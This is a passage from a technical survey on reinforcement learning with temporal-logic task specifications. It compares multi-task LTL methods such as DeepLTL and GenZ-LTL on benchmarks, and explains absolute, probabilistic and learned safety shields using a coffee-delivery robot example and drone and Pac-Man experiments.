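DeepLTL trains its policy without using any formulas. Each episode begins with a random sequence of pairs, each containing a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid. The agent receives 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for hitting a label it should avoid, and either event ends the episode. Training starts with single goals and moves on to longer sequences once the agent does well. To encode a sequence, the network adds up learned vectors for the labels in each set, so the order of labels within a set does not matter. A recurrent network then reads the pairs from last to first,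 which gives the most weight to the next goal. For an endless task, DeepLTL repeats the cycle only a fixed number of times.

Jackermeier and Abate showed that the error bound for eventual discounting, which discounts only visits to accepting states, extends to an average over many formulas. The bound does not cover the policies in their experiments, however, because they trained those with ordinary discounting. In a world of coloured zones, their method, DeepLTL, succeeded on 90% to 98% of runs, depending on the formula, compared with 85% to 89% for GCRL-LTL. DeepLTL's successful runs also took 23% to 42% fewer steps than GCRL-LTL's.

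### What short-sighted choices cost

Much of that difference in steps comes from looking ahead. In the task F(blue ∧ F green), for example, a robot on a straight line might have one blue zone three steps to its left, another four steps to its right, and a green zone one step past the second. A policy given only the goal "reach blue" goes left to the nearer zone, then has to walk eight steps back to green, for a total of eleven. If its input also includes the next goal, green, it goes right and finishes in five.

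Both blue zones have the same label, so the automaton has only one path and the policy has to choose between the zones. A better search of the automaton would therefore not help the first robot.

### One subgoal at a time

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) accept this drawback in *One Subgoal at a Time*. Their method, GenZ-LTL, splits the paths through the automaton into subgoals and gives the policy only the current one. Each subgoal has one label to reach and a set of labels to avoid. They argue that a policy trained on whole sequences will struggle with sequences longer than any in training, and that a robot often cannot see its later goals anyway. When they hid half the environment, GenZ-LTL succeeded more often than DeepLTL and broke fewer rules.

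The other main difference is how the two methods treat labels to avoid. DeepLTL can accept a violation in exchange for speed, like the learner that preferred the short, slippery route to delivery. GenZ-LTL makes avoidance a constraint. The labels it avoids are those that leave no path to acceptance, so after a single violation the run can no longer be accepted.

GenZ-LTL enforces the constraint by learning a second value function, V_h. At every step the agent receives a safety signal h, which is 1 if it has hit a forbidden label and −1 otherwise. V_h predicts the highest value h will take from that step on. In states where the policy can keep V_h at or below 0, it maximises its reward subject to that limit. In other states, it tries to reduce the violation. In practice, training subtracts a penalty whose weight the algorithm learns separately for each state.

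Training aims to enforce the "hard constraint" but doesn't guarantee that the policy will never violate it. The network fits V_h to average outcomes, so a route with a 5% chance of a violation gets a value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.9, which still satisfies the limit. This averaging matters less when actions have predictable effects. The method also has no shield, which is a separate component that blocks dangerous actions.

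GenZ-LTL also switches to another subgoal if the current one takes longer than a limit based on its training runs. In the formula ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), the robot may go either to a place that is both blue and green or to magenta. If the blue and green zones do not overlap, the first option is impossible, and the other methods tend to get stuck on it. GenZ-LTL can still fail on a satisfiable formula, because an early choice may rule out a later subgoal.

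Guo and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of four formulas in the zone world. On the simpler set, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 99% of runs and DeepLTL in 91%, but GenZ-LTL's successful runs took longer (255 steps against 220). On the set with longer sequences, GenZ-LTL both succeeded more often (98% against 87%) and finished faster (409 steps against 505). On these formulas, DeepLTL's difficulty with unfamiliar sequences outweighed the benefit of looking ahead.

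### Reducing what the robot sees

GenZ-LTL succeeds partly because it simplifies the robot's observations. Without this simplification, the policy would have to learn what each subgoal means for every arrangement of zones. If each subgoal names one colour to reach and any set of the others to avoid, there are 4 × 2³ = 32 subgoals with four colours and 5,120 with ten.

Once the subgoal is fixed, the policy only needs information about where the robot should go and where it must not. In the zone world, the robot has a separate distance scan for each colour. For "reach blue, avoid green and yellow", GenZ-LTL uses the blue scan as the "reach" scan and merges the green and yellow scans into one "avoid" scan. If green is 3 metres away and yellow is 1.2 metres away in the same direction, the merged scan shows 1.2 metres. GenZ-LTL drops the magenta scan, and the policy's input doesn't identify any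 colours.

This reduction rests on several assumptions:

- The observation separates into a part that has nothing to do with the propositions, such as the robot's speed, and one part for each label.
- The parts for different labels have the same form, apart from a fixed change such as a rotation of the sensor.
- The designer can write a rule for merging them that keeps the important information, such as taking the smaller distance.

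The office grid fails the first condition because the robot observes only its coordinates. A camera image is not separated by label either, although Guo and colleagues suggest using image segmentation to split it up. The coffee robot would also need the label "carrying coffee", which might come from a sensor in its gripper, and a gripper reading cannot be merged with distances to a wet floor. The reduction can also hide useful information. If entering a magenta zone would make a later goal unreachable, the robot needs to observe magenta even when the current subgoal does not involve it.

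### Unfamiliar formulas in SpecRLBench

In SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues tested five methods in a benchmark with 19 environment variants, including letter grids, coloured zones and a robot arm. For each result in the table below they trained five policies from different random seeds and ran each one 100 times. "Familiar" formulas come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The unfamiliar ones are longer, such as

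¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U (yellow ∧ F(blue ∧ (¬yellow U (magenta ∧ F blue))))))

which requires five visits in order, with a changing list of zones to avoid. The results for zone navigation were:

| Method | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Violations, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 15% |
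| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 1% |

The remaining runs reached the limit of 1,000 steps. Successful runs of GCRL-LTL and RAD-embeddings took more than 700 steps on average on the unfamiliar formulas, so some of their failed runs were probably following routes that were correct but too slow to finish within the limit.

Endless tasks exposed larger differences in safety. LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings cannot handle these tasks, and the other three broke a "never enter" rule in the following shares of zone runs:

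| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response: after one colour, go to another | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| Recurrence: keep visiting two colours | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| Persistence: settle in one colour | 23% | 17% | 4% |

Even 4% is high for a robot that is supposed to run forever. If every stretch of the same length carried the same independent risk, about half the robots would have broken the rule after 17 stretches. With the robot arm, GenZ-LTL's rate was 1% or less, though seeing no violations in 500 runs does not prove that the true rate is zero.

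Guo and colleagues also placed two robots in the same zone world and gave them a joint formula. They reused policies trained for a single robot and did not account for collisions. A central program tracked the formula and gave each robot its subgoals, always choosing the shortest path through the automaton.

| Joint task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each robot | 60% | 63% | 80% |
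| Meet in the same zones | 44% | 51% | 69% |
| A mixture of both | 63% | 57% | 80% |

To meet, both robots must be in the right place at the same time, but neither policy has information about what the other robot is doing. These success rates therefore indicate how far single-robot training carries over to teams, and a method designed for teams might do much better.

SpecRLBench's four authors also wrote the GenZ-LTL paper. They used the original code for the rival methods but changed some settings. The benchmark also divides observations into a part that depends on the propositions and a part that does not, which GenZ-LTL's reduction needs.

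### A benchmark from DeepLTL's authors

In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) rewrote six methods in one fast framework and came within 1.1 percentage points of the original code's success rates in the zone world. This is a useful check because two of the researchers created DeepLTL. Training ten DeepLTL policies took 8 minutes instead of 14 hours, so they could use ten seeds for every method and 512 runs for each policy and formula.

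StructLTL and SemLTL are the newest of the six methods. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) introduces StructLTL, which keeps DeepLTL's sequences but describes each step with a Boolean formula. An agent that has learned to reach a and to reach b can therefore attempt a ∧ b, which DeepLTL treats as an unrelated goal. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) introduces SemLTL, which uses automata whose states carry information about the task and builds them as the agent proceeds.

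The success rates on tasks that end were:

| Method | Letter grid | Zones | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | – |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| GenZ-LTL, reduced observations | 99% | 100% | 100% | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |

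GenZ-LTL therefore also leads in a comparison by a rival group, and the last two rows help explain why. With full observations instead of reduced ones, it still does well on letters and zones, so solving one subgoal at a time is a sound approach there. On the robot arm, its success rate falls from 100% to 45%, so nearly all of its advantage there comes from the reduction. In the warehouse, where the robot also carries objects, the reduction does not apply and StructLTL does best.

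The suite also includes tasks that require planning ahead. In one, the agent's first move puts it on one of two one-way conveyor belts. Both belts pass the same intermediate goals, but only one ends at the final goal. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, no better than always taking the same belt. Most of the methods that take the whole task as input kept high success rates even with 32 goals in the sequence.

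In another test, entering a purple zone removed every green zone for the rest of the episode. StructLTL succeeded in 93% of runs and DeepLTL in 84%, compared with 70% for GenZ-LTL and 67% for GCRL-LTL. SemLTL succeeded in only 68%, although its policy receives information about the whole task, so providing that information does not ensure that the policy learns to use it. These environments are artificial, but a real robot could face the same problem if a door locked behind it.

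Results for LTL2Action vary widely between papers. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it scored 0.91 out of 1 on familiar tasks with places to avoid and 0.93 on more deeply nested ones, but only 0.55 when more requirements were joined by "and". The same change lowered DeepLTL's score from 0.90 to 0.54 and that of LOTUS, the paper's own method, from 1.00 to 0.74. SpecRLBench's unfamiliar formulas often combine deeper nesting with extra requirements, which may account for part of LTL2Action's sharp drop there. A claim that a method generalises to unseen formulas is therefore of little use without a description of how those formulas differ from the training formulas.

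### New propositions

A new formula usually rearranges propositions the agent saw in training. A new proposition is harder to handle because the policy may have no input that represents it. LTL2Action gives each proposition its own position in a list of zeros and ones, so a policy trained only on blue and green has no position for red. In preliminary tests, Vaezipoor and colleagues replaced these lists with descriptions of the objects' features, and the agent could then handle some unseen objects.

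GenZ-LTL's reduction avoids the problem for new propositions of a familiar kind. Guo and colleagues added up to six new colours to the four in the zone world, each with its own distance scan. They tested tasks that required reaching three colours in order while avoiding two others on the way to each. The success rate was 96% with four colours and 93% with ten, without retraining. They describe handling propositions from a new kind of sensor, such as one for speed or heading, as an open problem.

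Even when the agent trains with all the propositions, adding more can make learning harder. Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents on the robot arm with a growing number of coloured zones and tested them on the same tasks. By 11 colours, GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL with full observations had lost most of their success rate. StructLTL was the strongest of the general methods up to nine colours, then declined sharply. Only GenZ-LTL with reduced observations was unaffected. None of the six methods could look ahead, handle many propositions and also work without a hand-written reduction.

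Some propositions differ only in a number, such as "the gripper is at position x". *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier et al., 2026) treats all of these as one template. A small network turns the value of x into the proposition's encoding, so the policy can use positions that never appeared in training. *PlatoLTL* also uses potential-based shaping, which rewards the robot for getting closer to its subgoal. In the paper's hardest environment, the two additions raised the success rates of existing methods from near zero to between 75% and 97%. A new template would still need training.

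*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) applies a similar division to robot skills. The robot uses demonstrations to learn separate behaviours, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer and flipping a switch. It then combines them when it receives a formula that was not in the data. The method still needs demonstrations of each basic behaviour.

Nearly all these experiments also assume perfect labels, which the simulator supplies. Pannacci and colleagues instead train the labeller and the policy together, and their agent lost little or no performance on unseen formulas more complex than those in training. But the labeller learns only the symbols that appear in the training tasks. To add the symbol "carrying coffee" to a robot trained only on places, a designer would have to train the labeller to recognise a cup in the gripper and the policy to pick one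 up.

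## Blocking unsafe actions when a model is available

Even GenZ-LTL, the safest of the multi-task methods, sometimes broke its "never enter" rules. A shield can prevent such violations or limit their probability if the designer has a model of how the environment responds to each action.

Bloem and colleagues built shields for ordinary control software in 2015, before Alshiekh's group adapted them to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Soon afterwards, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version that tolerates small risks. Researchers first used shields mainly in computer games and, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have only recently applied them to robotics and autonomous driving.

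### Working backwards from the wet floor

An absolute shield guarantees that the robot never enters the wet floor. To compute one, the designer ignores probabilities and treats everything outside the robot's control as an opponent trying to make the robot fail. This turns the model into a two-player game called a safety game. At each turn, the robot picks an action, and then the opponent picks any outcome the model allows.

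Suppose one corner of the office looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | carpet | carpet | carpet | carpet | carpet | office |
| Lower row | coffee | polished | polished | polished | polished | wet |

A shelf separates the two rows in columns 3 to 5. The coffee machine and the office are on carpet, where the robot moves normally. The polished floor slopes down to the right. If a move starts on a polished cell and does not end on carpet, the robot may slide two extra cells to the right. This includes moves that run into the shelf or a wall.

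The algorithm keeps a set of dangerous cells, which at first contains only the wet cell. In each round it adds every cell where, whatever action the robot takes, the opponent can choose an outcome that puts the robot in the set.

- Round 1 adds column 5 of the lower row. The robot's best move is left, but a slide would then take it from column 4 to the wet floor.
- Round 2 adds column 4. Moving left leads to column 3 or, after a slide, to column 5, which is already in the set.
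- Round 3 adds column 3, because a slide could take the robot to column 4.
- Round 4 adds nothing, because from column 2 the robot can step left or up onto carpet. The algorithm stops.

The cells outside the set form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome stays in that region. In the polished cell of column 2, the shield blocks "right", and also "down", because the robot would hit the wall and might slide to column 4. A robot in column 3 is still three ordinary moves from the puddle, but no choice of actions guarantees that it will avoid the puddle. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

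For G ¬w, the shield needs only the robot's cell. Other safety properties also require the automaton's state. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opened at 94 litres, the tank could be full before the valve was allowed to close, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. The game for this problem had 602 states.

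They proved that such a shield prevents every violation, always leaves at least one action available, and blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The model must include every outcome that can occur, but it needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. If the designer forgets to include that the polished floor is slippery, for example, the shield may not stop the robot from sliding into the puddle.

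### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. (One way to replace an action, called projection, is to pick the safe action closest to it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares projection with other methods.)

With a pre-shield, the agent learns as if the unsafe actions did not exist. This requires an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of PPO and DQN do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and with policies that are already trained, but the agent can credit a reward to the wrong action.

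Suppose the robot in column 2 chooses "right", the shield moves it up instead, and the robot goes on to deliver the coffee. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to "up", the action the robot carried out. If the agent also credits "right", it may come to prefer that action. This is harmless while the shield is running, but without the shield the robot would head for the puddle. Alternatively, the agent can receive a penalty for "right". It then tends to learn to avoid the action, but this is not guaranteed, so the shield has to stay on after training in this case too.

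In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent could also rank up to three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. The agent could then update its estimates for several actions after a single step. On a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it found the best path.

A learning algorithm keeps its convergence guarantee under shielding if the shield follows a fixed rule and the agent observes any state the shield has. The shield and the environment then together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on this one.

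### Allowing a small risk

An absolute shield treats a one-in-a-million slide like a certain one. Where some risk is unavoidable, it may leave the robot no safe action at all. A probabilistic shield uses the transition probabilities instead. It computes the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps, assuming that the robot takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

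risk_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x_{h−1}(s′), summed over all s′

x_h(s) = min over a of risk_h(s, a)

Unsafe states always have x = 1, and all other states have x₀ = 0. The shield allows an action if risk_h(s, a) ≤ ε, where ε is a limit the designer chooses. The horizon h might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Without a horizon, a small persistent risk would eventually lead to failure with probability 1, so the shield would be almost as strict as an absolute one.

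Suppose the robot slides on 5% of the moves where a slide is possible. With a 20-step horizon, the risks in the lower row are approximately:

| Action | Lowest achievable risk |
|---|---|
| Left or up from column 2 | 0 |
| Right from column 2 | 0.3% |
| Right from column 3 | 5.3% |

With a limit of 1%, the shield lets the robot move right from column 2 but not from column 3. If no action is within the limit, the shield needs a fallback, such as allowing only the least risky action.

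Jansen and colleagues used a relative limit instead. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is at most the risk of the safest action, so δ = 0.5 allows up to twice the minimum risk. At least one action is therefore always allowed. But if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk. In column 2, it would block "right" for every δ above 0.

### How small risks add up

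The formula for risk assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible later, but the shield does not force it to. The robot may take another risk at the next step, and the shield evaluates each risk separately. If the shield allows a 3% risk at each step and the robot takes it 20 times, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. To keep the total at 3% over those 20 steps, the shield could allow only about 0.15% per step.

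Könighofer and colleagues discuss this problem using an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe action A and a risky action B. The total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%, which allows the agent to take B at most once. They consider three rules for whether the shield should allow B at the second step:

1. Allow B, because the agent could still choose A from then on.
2. Allow B only if the agent did not take it at the first step.
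3. Never allow B.

They choose the first rule, although an agent that follows it can take B every time and exceed the limit. The second rule tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and it restricts the agent because of past risks that turned out well. The third works in this example, but in other environments it can block every action even when a safe policy exists.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) look for shields that keep the total risk within the limit. They first prove that no shield can always do this without ever interfering with an acceptable policy. Their counterexample is like a lift that takes the robot to one of two levels at random. On each level, the robot can choose a dry route or a short cut that always crosses a wet floor. The total risk must not exceed 50%.

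A policy that takes the short cut on only one of the floors is acceptable because it fails half the time, but a policy that takes it on both always fails. The shield can observe what the robot does on the floor where it arrives, but not what it would have done on the other. If the shield allows both short cuts, it also allows the policy that always fails. If it blocks either one, it interferes with an acceptable policy. This conflict does not arise when the limit is zero, so absolute shields can offer both guarantees.

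Heck and colleagues therefore propose several compromises:

- An optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the robot has taken and assumes that it would have acted safely on all other paths. With a total limit of 3%, it would allow one 3% risk in the 20-step example and then only the safest actions. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but it allows both short cuts in the lift example.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It always keeps the total within the limit, but it blocks both short cuts. In experiments it allowed no more than an absolute shield did.
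- A saturated shield can allow the short cut on one floor and block it on the other. It respects the limit, and it could not allow any further policy without breaking it.

Their program approaches a saturated shield by starting with one that allows only the safest actions. It then checks each choice the agent has made and allows it if the worst policy the shield would then permit still stays within the limit. The program can work from old logs or update the shield after each episode, but updating it during an episode would break the guarantee.

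One test used a drone agent that ignored safety and crashed with probability 24% when it had no shield:

| Shield | Crashes, 5% limit | Actions allowed, 5% limit | Crashes, 20% limit | Actions allowed, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0% | 21% | 0% | 21% |
| Fixed extra risk per action | 0.1% | 21% | 24% | 100% |
| Built after each episode | 4.9% | 25% | 16% | 54% |
| Built from logs | 5% | 26% | 20% | 66% |

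The second shield, a variant of the one by Jansen and colleagues, went from blocking almost as much as the absolute shield to blocking nothing. The last two stayed within both limits and still allowed more actions than the absolute shield. They must account for the agent's history, but even the slowest handled about 700 decisions per second, and none needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. These guarantees assume the designer knows the exact transition probabilities.

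### Two experiments with drones

Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package on a grid with buildings and a second drone. They built their absolute pre-shield on the assumption that the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so the shield's guarantee held however that drone behaved. The shielded agent never collided, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took because it did not have to learn to avoid the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, averaged over five runs.

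In a second experiment there was only one drone, but at each step the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The researchers used probabilistic shields with a 20-step horizon and three limits:

| Risk limit | Route the agent learned | Reward | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Shortest and narrowest gap | Lower than with a 3% or 5% limit | Most |
| 5% | Between the buildings, a little further from the walls | High | Fewer |
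| 3% | Much the same as with 5% | High | Fewer still |
| 0 | All the way round a building | Lower than with a 3% or 5% limit | Fewest |

The 3% and 5% limits also led to faster learning than no shield or a limit of zero. Under the 3% limit, the shield blocks any move that a single gust could turn into a crash, because a gust has a 5% chance of occurring. The drone can therefore crash only after at least two gusts. This keeps the accumulated risk much lower than in the 46% example, but only because of how the wind works in this environment.

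### Cost, scale and the Tempest tool

The first shields took at most two seconds to compute, because Alshiekh and colleagues used small, simplified models. Jansen and colleagues applied the same approach to Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mostly because each dot may or may not have been collected. The dots do not affect whether a ghost catches the player, and without them the model has about 10¹² states.

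That is still too many to analyse at once. The researchers looked only ten steps ahead, computed the risk from each ghost separately and split the work into many small models. The ghosts' behaviour came from observation, so the probabilities were estimates. The results over 300 training episodes were:

| Ghosts | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
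| 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

Mazes with more ghosts were also larger. With three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon was too short to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player, although the shield still raised the average score. A longer horizon might help but would take longer to compute.

Shields also take effort to set up. Tempest, a program from 2021, computes shields for probabilistic environments, but its users had to write a formal model and connect the output to their learning software by hand. Pranger and Könighofer's *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* adds TempestPy, a Python library that makes this connection. The designer supplies a model, a safety property and a risk limit, and may also have to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model.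 Before training, the library computes and stores the risk of every action in every state, so the designer can change the limit without repeating the calculation.

The extension also includes MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents, and generates their formal models automatically. In one of these worlds, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With a shield that limited risk to 1% or 0.1%, it earned high rewards early and fell in only a few times. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In another world, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid an opponent, while the shielded one quickly reached its goal.

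Tempest lists every state of its model individually, which limits it to small state spaces. For anything other than MiniGridSafe, the designer still has to write the model.

### Why liveness is hard to enforce

A shield for F o would have to make an idle robot go to the office at some point. But however long the robot has waited, it may be about to go on its own, so any intervention could be premature.

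A deadline solves this by turning the requirement into a safety property. If the robot must reach the office within 50 steps, the designer adds the number of remaining steps to the game's state. On the small grid, the coffee machine is six moves from the office. When a robot at the machine has six steps left, the shield blocks every action that does not bring it closer to the office.

Without a deadline, a shield can at least keep the robot out of states from which the office is unreachable. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of stopping a drone from draining its battery before it arrives. With such a shield, an agent that keeps trying every allowed action at random will eventually reach its goal, but one that has learned to keep waiting may never reach it.

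*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that changes the policy's probabilities instead of waiting for a violation. The software works out which moves the robot must keep making to satisfy the formula, and the shield makes those moves more likely. The user can adjust the strength of this effect during a run. The method works on trained policies and needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. If the robot can get from any safe state to any other, a weak enough setting keeps the expected reward as close as desired to the best possible without a shield. With a weak setting, however, the robot may take a very long time to deliver its coffee.

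Some liveness requirements also depend on the environment's cooperation. The robot can keep delivering coffee only if someone keeps refilling the machine. In GR(1), a fragment of LTL, the designer can write such assumptions next to the robot's goals. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that detects when an assumption fails and uses inductive logic programming to repair the specification, weakening the goals only when necessary. In a mine-pump simulation and the video game Seaquest, agents with this shield satisfied their specifications and earned nearly the best possible reward.

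### Shields for several agents

One central shield for several robots has to cover every combination of their positions. On the 108-cell office grid, two robots have 11,664 joint positions and five have about 15 billion. Separate shields are smaller, but if each treats the other robots as opponents, they may stop two robots from passing each other even in a wide corridor. Shields that rely on cooperation have to account for the information each robot has about the others, and most verification problems of this kind are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

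Researchers have built both central and separate shields for multiple agents in restricted settings. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a method that computes shields during operation instead of preparing for every situation in advance. It cites experiments in which shaping the reward did not keep groups of agents safe. Pranger and Könighofer mention a more recent approach that divides the problem so that each agent's shield relies on guarantees about how the others will behave. Their extension of Tempest can protect a group of agents against others that act as opponents, and its risk values are correct for the worst case.

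### Do shields hinder learning?

Könighofer and colleagues accept the common objection that an agent can learn less if it cannot explore freely, since visiting unsafe states may help it understand its task. In their wind experiment, the shield with a limit of zero led to a lower reward than the more permissive ones. Replacing actions can also slow exploration, and some shielded agents on the 15 × 9 grid settled on a worse path.

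In most published experiments, though, shields made learning faster or left it unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents learned faster in a driving simulation and in the water-tank task, and performed equally well in Seaquest. A shielded agent does not spend its early episodes crashing and starting again. But researchers who propose shields ran most of these tests, often on tasks where avoiding accidents is the hard part.

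*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that a shield need not reduce an agent's final performance. It studied safety filters, which resemble post-shields but work directly on continuous states. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. Every perfectly safe policy therefore remains available, and the filter turns any unsafe action into a safe one. As a result, the best return with the filter equals the best return of any policy that never fails, and the agent does not need to know that the filter exists.

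The theorem assumes a perfect filter and an agent that starts in the safe region. It concerns the end of training, so it does not rule out slower learning before then. It also requires a learning algorithm that converges, which deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee. For this reason, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) criticises shields that simply reject actions. Its method adjusts the policy's probabilities according to how safe each action is, and has a convergence guarantee for deep reinforcement learning.

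Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. One checked each action by simulating whether the car could still stop safely afterwards. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as without one. The stopping check made learning much faster when the car had to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled area. The effect was smaller in a navigation task, where the shortest route was often safe.

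The lower reward in the wind experiment is consistent with the theorem. The drone took a longer route because a limit of zero rules out every route with any risk, so the lost reward came from the requirement and not from poor exploration. A shield built from a coarse model can also reduce reward. If the model marks a dry carpet cell as polished, the shield may block the best route even though that route is safe.

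## Blocking unsafe actions when the model is unknown

A designer may know that the polished floor is slippery but not how often the robot slides. If she guesses 5% and the true rate is 15%, a shield built from her guess will let through actions that exceed its risk limit. She can estimate the model from data instead, or let the agent learn which actions are dangerous. Either way, the shield starts with little or no information, so it matters whether the safety guarantee takes effect from the first step of training, after enough data, or only in the limit.

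### Estimating the model with error margins

Suppose a move beside the puddle put the robot on the wet floor in 20 of 1,000 trials. The observed risk is 2%, but the true risk could be higher. Hoeffding's inequality says that, with confidence 1 − δ,

true risk ≤ observed risk + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of trials. For 95% confidence and 1,000 trials, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the true risk could be as high as 5.9%, and a shield with a 5% limit must block the move. If 10,000 trials give the same 2%, the upper bound falls to 3.2% and the shield can allow it.

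*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to a whole model by putting an interval around every transition probability and computing the shield for the worst case the intervals permit. It uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution and are much tighter than Hoeffding's when the observed risk is small.

A 95% interval for one transition is not enough, however. In a model with 1,000 transitions, about 50 such intervals could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the designer has to divide the 5% chance of error among them, which widens each interval. For an observed risk of 2%, the upper bounds are:

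| Method | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one transition | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Hoeffding, 1,000 transitions at once | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson, one transition | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson, 1,000 transitions at once | 4.4% | 2.6% |

Data alone can never show that a transition is impossible. If the robot has not slid once in 1,000 trials on carpet, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the risk of sliding still extends to almost 0.4%. The designer therefore has to know either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability of any possible transition.

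The shield must also stop small risks from adding up. It gives the agent a risk budget, and before each move the agent must declare how much budget it will assign to each possible next state. In the lift example, where the total limit was 50% and each level had a short cut across a wet floor, the agent could assign 100% to the upper level and 0% to the lower one. Because the agent declares this in advance, the method avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues. If the data show only that the lift goes up between 40% and 60% of the time, the shield assumes 60%. The agent can then assign at most 83% to the upper level, because 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5.

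If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows stays within the limit during and after training. As the intervals shrink, the reward approaches the best that any safe policy could earn. But the guarantee does not cover data collection. The experiments used trials from a simulator, and a robot that had to gather them on a real floor would do so without this protection.

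The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. They compared it with a shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. That shield often earned a high reward but frequently broke the safety limit when samples were few. The robust shields kept to the limit and earned less until they had more data. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the limit. The theorem is better evidence of safety than the measured rates, because each rate came from only 15 episodes. A policy that fails 10% of the time would get through 15 episodes without a failure about one time in five.

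### Learning to estimate risk

The method that Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) present in *PROSH* needs no model. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour, such as 1 for each step outside a boundary, and limits the expected total. The method, ProSh, trains a critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest future cost still achievable after each action. A backup policy is meant to choose the action with the lowest estimate.

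ProSh adjusts the probabilities of actions instead of blocking them outright. Suppose the robot has a cost budget of 0.05. Its policy chooses "right" half the time, at an estimated cost of 0.12, and "left" the other half, at no cost. Ignoring discounting, the average cost is 0.06, which is over budget. ProSh therefore replaces the policy's choice with the backup action, "left", one time in six. The robot then goes right about 42% of the time, and the average cost falls to 0.05.

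The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If its estimate is never wrong by more than Δ, for any state and action, then

expected cost ≤ budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

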